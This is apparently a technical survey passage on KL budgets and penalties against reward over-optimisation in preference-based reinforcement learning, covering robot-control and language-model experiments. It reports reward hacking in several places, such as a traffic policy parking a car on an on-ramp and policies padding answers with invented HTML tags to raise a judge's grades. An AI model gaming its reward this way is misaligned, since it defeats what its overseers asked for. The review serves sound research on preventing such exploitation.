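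This rule fails if the reward model assigns low uncertainty to a wrong prediction. In the drawer example, suppose many comparisons of slow pulls give the straight-line reward a slope of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The model then predicts that raising the speed from 5 to 20 increases the reward by 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The true reward falls by 0.75, so the prediction is wrong by 15 standard deviations. More comparisons of slow pulls would shrink the standard deviation and enlarge the budget without correcting the error.

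The choice of features can cause the same problem. On the continuous tasks, Wirth and colleagues used radial basis functions, which respond to states near chosen samples. The usual bell-shaped kind fades to zero with distance, so all sets of weights predict a reward close to zero far from every sample. The estimated uncertainty is therefore smallest where there are no data. A confidence-linked budget needs a reward model whose uncertainty grows away from the data.

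The revised version of actor-critic REPS used uncertainty for the opposite purpose, adding a bonus proportional to the standard deviation of the reward estimate to draw the policy towards states with uncertain rewards. The bonus helped on the gridworld and made little difference on the swing-up task. Such a bonus makes sense when further comparisons can resolve the uncertainty, but without them it would push the policy towards states where the reward estimate is most likely to be wrong.

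### TRPO under a changing reward

Christiano and colleagues trained policies for eight simulated robot tasks with TRPO. They kept settings that had worked under ordinary rewards and adjusted only the entropy bonus. They adjusted it because TRPO relies on its trust region to maintain exploration, which may not be enough when the reward keeps changing.

They set the entropy bonus to 0.01 on every task except the swimmer, where they used 0.001. Unlike a KL budget, the right size of an entropy bonus depends on the scale of the reward. They had already rescaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 1, but the exception for the swimmer shows that one value still didn't suit every task.

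With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may give more useful guidance because it assigns credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward. The results show that one set of TRPO settings can work on several robot tasks under an imperfect reward, as long as new feedback keeps arriving. The experiments did not vary the size of the KL limit, so they cannot be used to determine which size works best.

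When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, performance was poor overall because the reward models captured only part of the true reward. They trained the Atari agents with advantage actor-critic, which has no trust region, so the Pong failure described earlier is not evidence against KL limits. They ran the same test on the robot tasks with TRPO but describe no particular failure there.

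The timing of feedback also mattered. A quarter of the comparisons on the robot tasks came from the untrained policy. The rate of new comparisons then fell to half its initial value after 2 million time steps and to a quarter after 6 million. Progress on the hopper was irregular because one contractor did not follow the usual schedule.

In the drawer example, how far the policy can overshoot the best speed depends on both the KL budget and the timing of feedback. Suppose people compare new pulls after every k updates, and each refit makes the reward model the straight line that best fits the true reward near the current mean speed. The line slopes upwards when the mean is below 10 centimetres per second and downwards when it is above 10. If a refit comes just before the mean reaches 10, the policy overshoots for k more updates, by up to k√(2ε) for a standard deviation of 1. The table gives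 the largest resulting loss in true reward for a pull at the mean speed.

| Budget per update | Refit every 10 updates | Refit every 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 nats | 0.20 | 5.00 |

The loss is proportional to εk², so halving the interval k between refits reduces it as much as cutting the budget ε to a quarter. Unlike a smaller budget, faster feedback does not slow learning, but it takes more human time.

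### Hand-written rewards with known flaws

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies control tasks where the reward is a plausible formula with a serious omission. In a traffic simulator, the training reward is the average speed of all cars, while the true reward is a short average commute. The learned policy parks a car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind the parked car wait indefinitely. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the training reward prioritizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In a pandemic simulator, it omits the political damage from lockdown decisions.

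The penalty in these experiments measures distance from a fixed reference policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the base policy. They trained it to imitate a standard model of human driving, an established insulin controller, or a mixture of hand-designed and real government strategies. They count a policy as exploiting the reward if it earns less true reward than the base policy.

The experiments compared penalties that differ in two ways. A penalty can compare the probabilities of actions in each state, as is usual for language models, or it can compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. A separate network has to estimate the difference between occupancy measures. The penalty can also use either KL divergence or χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average of P/Q − 1 under P, where P is the new policy's distribution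 and Q is the base policy's. If the new policy visits a state 100 times as often as the base policy, each visit contributes ln 100, or about 4.6, to the average for KL divergence and 99 to the average for χ².

The table shows median true returns over five runs, with the best coefficient for each type of penalty.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
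| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1,330 | −12.20 | −73,400 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1,250 | −11.73 | −48,900 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
| True reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

The runs without a penalty are evidence about limits measured from the current policy, because Laidlaw and colleagues trained all the policies using PPO with a target KL divergence for each update: 0.02 nats for traffic, 0.01 for the pandemic and 0.001 for glucose. Policies in these runs still exploited the flawed reward on every task. Training on the glucose task lasted 500 iterations, and 500 equal shifts of 0.001 nats in the same direction can move a normal action distribution 250 nats from where it started. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the PPO settings so that exploitation would occur without a penalty, so the runs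 show that small targets per update can fail but not how often they do.

A penalty on the KL divergence between the trained policy's action distribution and the base policy's largely prevented the collapse on all three tasks. With this penalty, training improved substantially on the base policy in the traffic task but gained almost nothing in the pandemic and glucose tasks.

### How the best coefficient differed

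The best coefficient for the KL penalty on actions was 1,200 times as large for glucose as for traffic. Much of this difference comes from the units of reward. The coefficients are easier to compare when each coefficient β is divided by σ, the standard deviation of the training reward under the base policy.

| Task | Best β, actions | β/σ, actions | Best β, occupancy | β/σ, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
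| Traffic | 0.00025 | 1.25 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| Pandemic | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Glucose | 0.3 | 6 | 0.015 | 0.30 |

Reusing one task's coefficient on another without rescaling it would have been dangerous. On the glucose task, a coefficient of 0.0003, close to the best one for traffic, gave a return of −593,600, hardly better than no penalty. On the traffic task, a coefficient of 0.01, the largest tested, was much too large and kept the policy near the base policy, with a return of −2,110.

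After rescaling, the best coefficients for actions still differed by a factor of eight, but this overstates the difference because returns on two of the tasks didn't clearly favor one coefficient. On the pandemic task, every coefficient from 0.03 to 1.2 gave nearly the same median return. On the glucose task, returns varied irregularly with the coefficient and also differed widely between runs with the same coefficient. A setting near β = σ would have avoided the worst outcomes on all three tasks, but on the glucose task the policy's return would still have been about 22% below the base policy's.

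With KL measured on occupancy, the rescaled coefficients agreed much more closely. This might mean the occupancy measure better captures the relevant change in behaviour, but three tasks are weak evidence. With χ² measured on occupancy, the best rescaled coefficients ranged from 0.02 to 0.2.

### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

The glucose task shows why limits on actions can be insufficient. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the distribution of actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any penalty in a broad class of penalties on action distributions, there is a task and a flawed reward for which some policy raises the penalised objective and lowers the true reward.

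The proof uses a state that the policy leaves permanently with probability 1 − γ at each step, which is 1% for γ = 0.99. If a new policy raises this probability to 2%, the KL divergence between the two action distributions is less than 0.004 nats in either direction, well within TRPO's usual limit of 0.01. However, the share of discounted time spent in the next state, rather than the original one, rises from about half to about two thirds. If the flawed reward favours the next state and the true reward favours the original one, this small change in actions does considerable harm.

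A penalty on the occupancy measure would reflect this shift. Using χ² instead of KL adds protection against rare, extreme errors. In the earlier heavy-tailed example with a threshold of 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.15 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 100,000. This protection requires the reward to have finite variance, because with even heavier tails the χ² divergence can also become arbitrarily small.

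### Setting the penalty from measured accuracy

Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a penalty whose strength depends on the accuracy of the reward. Let r be the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the base policy's states and actions. They prove that

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × {(learned gain)/σ_learned − √[(1 − r²) χ²]}

where both gains are relative to the base policy, each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy, and χ² is the divergence between occupancy measures. The gains are in reward per step. Suppose training raises the learned reward by 0.4 standard deviations at a χ² divergence of 0.25.

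| Correlation r | Guaranteed true gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | None |

The corresponding penalty subtracts σ_learned √(1 − r²) × √χ² from the learned return, so a more accurate reward needs a weaker penalty. Unlike the bound M√(2ε), this result does not require a limit on the largest error. The designer can estimate r from true evaluations of the base policy's behaviour. If the mean squared error on that behaviour is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.9. Laidlaw and colleagues searched over coefficients in their experiments instead of calculating them from r, so the results do not test this formula directly.

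The guarantee requires the limit to be measured from a fixed reference policy, because r describes the reward's accuracy only on the base policy's behaviour. If the limit were measured from the current policy, the designer would need to re-estimate r whenever the policy had moved appreciably. In the drawer example, a few evaluations with the true reward at intervals could show that the correlation had turned negative after the mean speed passed 10.

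### Setting the budget from the amount of data

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, link the KL budget ε to the amount of data. Their method learns from a fixed collection of recorded movements and measures KL divergence from the distribution of that collection. They note that a good ε depends on the number of action dimensions and that larger datasets usually allow larger budgets, so they choose a target effective sample size and calculate ε from it.

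The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative as the reweighted ones. The usual formula is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 1,000 recordings have weights of 3 for the better half and 1 for the rest, the effective size is 2,000²/5,000 = 800, and the KL divergence of the reweighted data from the original is 0.13 nats. For a large dataset, the effective size is the actual size divided by 1 + χ², so a target for the effective size amounts to a limit on the χ² divergence from the data.

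A target effective sample size prevents the policy from relying on a handful of recordings, but it does not measure whether the learned scores are right. A scoring function that consistently gives damaging movements higher scores can produce the same weights, and so the same effective sample size, as a correct one.

Taranovic and colleagues separately address errors in how a learned reward divides a score among individual steps. People compare whole segments of movement, so the comparisons determine only a segment's total score. If a five-step segment scores 5, the model might assign 1 to every step, or 5 to the first and 0 to the rest. Both divisions fit the comparisons equally well, but an ordinary update would reinforce different actions depending on which one the model learned. PAWS avoids relying on this arbitrary division by weighting every action in a segment by the segment's total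 score. Taranovic and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed existing preference-based methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks. This result supports the combined method, including its use of segments, but does not show how much the budget rule contributed.

### Budget and accuracy together

None of these experiments varies the KL limit and the accuracy of the reward together. The revised actor-critic REPS comes closest, with one set of runs that used different budgets and another, on the swing-up task, that added random noise to the returns before each comparison. Learning still succeeded with the noise, but it needed many more comparisons at the highest noise level. The noise was random, so these runs did not test the effect of a persistent error in the reward.

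Comparisons with methods that have no limit on each update don't isolate the effect of the KL limit either. Taranovic and colleagues note that many preference-based methods use off-policy learning, which reuses old experience and relabels it as the reward changes. Replacing TRPO with such a method removes the KL limit but also changes the use of data and the exploration, so any of these changes could explain a difference in scores.

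A direct test could build on the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues. They already trained reward models on 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated answers, and these models would differ in accuracy. Repeating each condition with several TRPO budgets and measuring true reward throughout training would show whether less accurate rewards need smaller budgets and whether the same budget works across tasks. Further runs with feedback only at the start would show whether a smaller budget prevents over-optimisation or only delays it.

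## Language-model experiments scored by a second reward

Researchers who study over-optimisation in language models often use a second, stronger reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of the true reward. A simulator can compute a robot's true reward, but no formula gives the true quality of a summary or an answer, and asking people to rate every stage of training would cost too much. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a weaker reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains only on the weaker one. Researchers score the policy with both models during training and plot the scores against its KL divergence from the reference policy; over-optimisation begins where the gold score starts to fall.

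### The first measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and weaker reward models with 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was always labelled as the preferred one. The policy, which usually had 1.2 billion parameters, had already learned to imitate answers written by people.

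They optimised the learned reward in two ways. One was PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, without changing the policy's parameters. Its KL divergence from the starting policy follows from n alone:

D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The best of 1,000 answers is therefore 5.9 nats from the starting policy, and the best of 60,000 is 10 nats from it.

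One prompt was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. The table shows some of the answers with the highest learned reward.

| Answers generated | Subject of the chosen answer | Learned reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado answer is a clear case of over-optimisation. In the last row, the gold model scored "pothole" above the correct answer, "sponge", which shows a weakness of the design. Gold reward is only a stand-in for the true reward, so these experiments cannot detect the gold model's own errors.

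### The shape of the curve

Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed simple curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted

best-of-n: gold reward = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (a − b ln d)

where the starting policy scores zero. (The paper calls the constants α and β, but this β is not a KL coefficient.) The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the starting policy.

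Both curves rise, peak and fall. Setting their slopes to zero gives the position of the peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d where the gain is gone | a/b | exp(a/b) |
| KL where the gain is gone, relative to KL at the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

The drawer example follows the first formula exactly. If the standard deviation of the pulling speed stays at 1, the true reward of a pull at the mean speed is 0.75 + 0.14d − 0.02d². It peaks at 12.5 nats, where the mean speed is 10, and returns to its starting value at 50 nats.

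The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several alternatives on the data.

Under reinforcement learning, a larger reward model left a almost unchanged and lowered b. Small changes in b move the peak a long way. If a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. A KL ceiling that suits one reward model could therefore stop training on a better one far too early. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although these were the only two sizes tested.

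Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores even where the extra length no longer helps. Random noise in the learned reward would not explain the fall. If the true reward and the noise were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, each extra unit of learned reward would still bring half a unit of true reward.

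### A KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most runs. In one set, they varied the coefficient β of a penalty measured from the starting policy. A larger β made the policy settle at a shorter distance, but the gold reward at a given distance was the same as in an unpenalised run, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. A larger β also raised the learned reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be especially sensitive to the training settings.

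These runs also test limits on single updates, because PPO restrains each update. Without a penalty, the divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as happens when every update moves the policy in the same direction. Restraining each update therefore did not stop the policies from drifting or over-optimising.

PPO's clipping may still have reduced over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues note that it makes the divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly, and that this seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty did. They say they do not know why. They did not report runs with different clipping margins, which would have tested the effect of clipping.

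A later experiment casts doubt on whether a penalty always amounts to early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues trained three sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5 to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial model, labelled the comparisons and judged the final responses against reference responses. The researchers stopped all runs early, based on the win rate during training.

| Policy size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
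|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If the penalty had only replaced early stopping, the last two columns should have been similar. They may differ because Ackermann and colleagues took a single gradient step on each batch. Clipping has no effect on that step, so their unpenalised runs lacked the restraint that PPO provided in Gao and colleagues' runs. This explanation is a guess, because the two groups also used different models and judges.

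### How far the comparisons can take the policy

Training the reward model on more comparisons made it safer to optimise, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much safer. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for an idealised case in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. With m comparisons and a ceiling of K nats from the reference policy, the gain in true reward is at most

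σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pm))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful ceiling therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If pm is 1,000, the limit set by the data equals that of a 7.6-nat ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons raise this to 9.9 nats.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward rose in line with the square root of ln m, and this relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels contained no noise. For the smallest reward model, a curve in ln m fitted about equally well, so the exact square-root form is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, both within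 about 9 nats of the reference policy. Neither method trained a policy, and reinforcement learning often moves much further from the reference.

In the proof that the bound is nearly attainable, the learned reward is the exact average of the true reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a reward too hard wastes KL but does no harm. A neural network, however, can be confidently wrong about responses that the comparisons don't cover, so a designer can't use the rule to work out how much harm an excessive ceiling would do.

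Gao and colleagues considered splitting a distance d into k equal rounds and refitting the reward model on new comparisons before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is b d ln k higher than after a single round of distance d. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 10, a single round ends at 0.8, past its peak, while four rounds end at 6.3. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very short rounds, where the fitted curve no longer holds.

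### Moving the reference without new feedback

A reference reset also divides training into rounds but keeps the same reward model. Ackermann and colleagues ran the most direct test of measuring KL from a recent policy. They trained policies from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen 2.5, to summarise Reddit posts. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries. They used a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

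The experiments compared policies trained with a fixed reference policy to policies trained with a reference policy that was reset every 200 gradient steps, with β chosen separately for each method. The table shows how often the gold model rated the policy's summary above a reference summary.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
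| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped substantially in three of the four cases and made almost no difference in the fourth. The smaller Pythia policy with resets outperformed the larger one with a fixed reference.

k rounds with coefficient β have the same ideal solution as one run with β/k, so a weaker penalty would explain this if the outcome depended only on the ideal solution. Ackermann and colleagues therefore compared a run with resets and β = 0.3 to a run without resets and β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps and five resets, the first run's effective coefficient was 0.05, close to the second run's 0.06. The learned rewards were also similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Ackermann and colleagues plot this difference but do not state its size. No fixed coefficient they tried matched the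 resets at the same KL divergence from the starting policy.

They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/k in round k. This did better than a constant coefficient but worse than resets. They argue that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it reached in the previous round, while a weaker pull towards the original reference does not.

Measurements during training gave some support to this account. At the start of each round, the learned reward rose quickly and the gradient became large. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and small random changes to the policy's parameters lowered the learned reward less than before. The reward model also became better at predicting the gold model's preferences between the policy's own summaries, so the next round started where the learned reward was more accurate. These changes occurred together,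 which does not prove that moving to a region where the learned reward was flatter caused the improvement in accuracy.

The interval between resets also mattered. Longer rounds generally gave a higher gold reward for the same KL divergence, but rounds of 400 steps were impractical. The result is therefore weak support for limits on single updates, which move the anchor far more often. With a reset after every gradient step, the penalty would have no effect, because the KL divergence is at its minimum and has zero gradient when the policy equals the reference.

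The benefit did not carry over reliably to the instruction-following task. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process, including reward-model training, three times with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| | First repetition | Second repetition | Third repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| Reference resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |

Resets did better only in the third repetition, which had the most accurate reward model. They did slightly worse with less accurate reward models, which is expected because resets remove the limit on total drift. Three repetitions are too few to establish the pattern.

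### Resets without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It uses the exponential solution for a KL penalty in reverse. If π is proportional to π_ref exp(R/β), then the reward for which the policy π is optimal is

R(a) = β ln [π(a)/π_ref(a)] + a constant

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy until its predictions match the recorded choices.

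Leaving out the reward model does not remove over-optimisation. Rafailov et al. (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and related methods also deteriorated at larger KL divergences, often within one pass through the comparisons. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred these policies' responses, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A tight KL limit had its own drawback, since policies trained under one relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation.

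Trust-region DPO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. Despite the name, it sets no hard limit on an update. After each reset, the policy learns the same preferences again. Suppose 73% of people prefer one response to another, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With β = 0.5, DPO multiplies the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's by 7.4. A reset returns the reward difference implied by the formula to zero, so training on the same comparisons multiplies the ratio by 7.4 again. After three rounds, the ratio is about 400 times its original value, although people's preference has not become stronger.

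In the summarisation test of Ackermann and colleagues, these resets changed little.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| Trust-region DPO | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues designed the method for a different problem. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, including the preferred one, and they argue that moving the reference prevents this. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help GRPO by steering it away from sharp peaks in the reward model, whereas DPO doesn't use one. They call this speculation, but the results at least show that moving the reference is not enough by itself to produce the gains seen with GRPO.

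### Rewards that need less restraint

A KL penalty is most useful when the reward is easy to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with two kinds of reward. One came from a rule-based check of the final answer, and the other from a small language model that received the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. Both also included points for formatting. The table shows the share of test problems each policy solved, a measure that doesn't depend on a gold model.

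| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the policies learned to raise the judge's grades by adding brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing, but under the rule-based reward it lowered the smaller policy's accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues used β = 0.05, which they had not tuned for this task, so a weaker penalty might have done less harm. Their alternative, gradient regularisation, penalises steep gradients of the learned reward to favour flat regions. It did best in all four cases.

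Another approach makes the reward model itself more cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and then adjust it to minimise

(average reward of best-of-n responses − average reward of reference responses) + c × prediction loss

The best-of-n responses are the ones the current reward model scores highest, so they are likely to include some that it overrates. Minimising the first part lowers their scores. The second part, weighted by c, keeps the model consistent with the human comparisons. The adjusted model therefore gives a low estimate where the comparisons leave the reward uncertain.

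Xu and colleagues trained summarisation policies with PPO on both reward models. A larger language model compared the summaries with human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The KL penalty was essential with the ordinary reward and slightly harmful with the pessimistic one. A policy 114 nats from the reference performed about as well as one 9.2 nats away, so a large divergence does not by itself indicate over-optimisation. However, the best results with the two reward models differed by only 0.6 percentage points. The second task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the language model that labelled the comparisons also scored the results. The pessimistic reward without a KL penalty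 reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary reward with a penalty.

The theoretical guarantee for this method is narrower than these results. It applies to best-of-n policies whose responses the comparisons cover well, and it assumes that the network can represent the true reward. The experiments used n = 64, which corresponds to only 3.2 nats, while PPO moved the policy 114 nats. In the drawer example, the fastest of 64 pulls from the starting policy averages about 7.3 centimetres per second, so pessimistic training would not directly lower the scores of pulls at 15 or 20, where the straight-line reward does the most damage.

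Both methods still require choosing a strength. Ackermann and colleagues had to tune gradient regularisation for the instruction-following task, just as they tuned β. For summarisation, they searched β between 0.03 and 0.10 with a fixed reference, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets.

### Implications for control tasks

The design transfers easily to control, but a suitable KL limit does not. In the drawer example, the true reward peaks 12.5 nats from the starting policy when the standard deviation of the speed is 1, and at 50 nats when it is 0.5, although the best speed is the same. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour greatly.

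These experiments also differ from control tasks. Each response counts as a single decision, so an action doesn't affect later situations. In the glucose simulator, the harm came from such delayed effects. Language-model training also begins with a competent policy, so staying close to it is a reasonable precaution, but a robot that starts with random movements must move far from its starting policy to learn anything.

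None of these experiments varied the limit on each update, but their plots suggest a way to test its effect. One could train the same simulated robot on one flawed reward with several KL budgets and plot the true reward against the total divergence from the starting policy. If the curves coincide, the budget only changes how fast the policy moves along them. If smaller budgets give higher curves, they also lead to better policies at the same divergence. In the drawer example with a constant spread, the curves must coincide because only the mean speed can change. A robot with many joints can reach the same divergence with many different policies, so its curves could differ.

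## KL settings reported by developers of language models

Technical reports and public training code show which KL settings language model developers chose. They are weaker evidence than experiments because each report usually describes one final recipe, and recipes differ in reward, data and algorithm as well as KL setting.

### A target for total drift

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model on rewards fitted to human choices, with a KL penalty measured from the starting model. Runs with the same coefficient β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some tasks, they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

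e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β (1 + 0.1e)

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" set a KL target of 10 nats for continuing a story in a positive tone and 6 nats for continuing it descriptively. A controller adjusts the KL penalty coefficient, β, to keep the policy near the target. Suppose the target is 10 nats, β is 0.1, and the policy is 15 nats from the starting model. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller caps at 0.2. It then raises β by a tenth of that, or 2%, to 0.102. At this maximum rate, β takes about 35 steps to double. The controller targets total drift from the starting model, whereas PPO's adaptive rule targets the size of each update.

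For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues fixed the KL coefficient β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The resulting policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, yet people preferred their summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers worked quickly by checking mainly for copying. Because the starting model already copied sometimes, staying close to it gave little protection against this flaw in the feedback.

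### From controllers to fixed coefficients

*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) still used an adaptive KL coefficient, starting between 0.2 and 0.4, for training on learned style rewards. The researchers discarded runs that ended with a KL divergence above 20 because, in their experience, larger values came with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

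A KL controller can also disrupt training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes PPO runs with an initial KL coefficient of 0.05 in which the reward began to fall midway through training because the policy had moved so far from the starting model that the KL penalty dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher learned reward at a much larger divergence, but its responses were not necessarily better.

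*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports human ratings for models trained with different fixed KL coefficients. Ratings were best at coefficients of about 0.01 and 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. This is stronger evidence than most developers' reports provide, because people scored the results and the coefficient was varied on a single task, but it does not show that the same values suit other tasks.

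Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes a return to small fixed KL coefficients, or to none. The developers of TRL, a widely used training library, have deleted its adaptive controller. Another codebase, open-instruct, now defaults to a fixed coefficient of 0.05. Individual runs can differ from this default, and the public log of an OLMo-2-7B run from open-instruct shows a coefficient of zero. Over about a million episodes of that run, the reward rose, while the divergence from the starting model rose at first and then fluctuated. Removing the penalty therefore doesn't always make the divergence keep growing.

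### DeepSeek's settings for reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1's precursor, R1-Zero, with GRPO and rewards from rule-based checks of answers and format. The developers set the KL coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The paper explains that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that the resets balance exploration against stability.

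Training lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400. If the reward had stayed the same and each period had reached its optimum, the final policy would have matched that of a single run with a KL coefficient of about 0.00004. The KL penalty could slow drift within each period but did little to limit total drift.

For the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1 itself, the developers also set the clipping margin to 10, where 0.2 is common. At this setting, a response's probability must grow elevenfold before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. The lower limit on the probability ratio is −9, which has no effect because the ratio cannot be negative. They report that a low margin cuts off the gradients of many tokens and worsens performance, while a high one may make training unstable.

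A second stage of 1,700 steps kept most of these settings. DeepSeek's developers used rewards from preference models only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. They thus relied on early stopping for the learned reward, even though their recipe included a KL penalty.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later model, states that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in some domains, such as mathematics. The report gives no coefficients or measurements with this claim. The claim supports, for language models, the idea behind using a separate β for each task, which Zentner and colleagues proposed for control but did not test.

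| Source | Task | Reward | KL measured from | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Story continuation | Learned | Starting model | Adaptive, target 6 or 10 nats |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summarisation | Learned | Starting model | 0.03 or 0.1 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Following instructions | Learned | Starting model | Best near 0.01 and 0.02 |
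| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reasoning | Rule-based | Reference reset every 400 steps | 0.001 |
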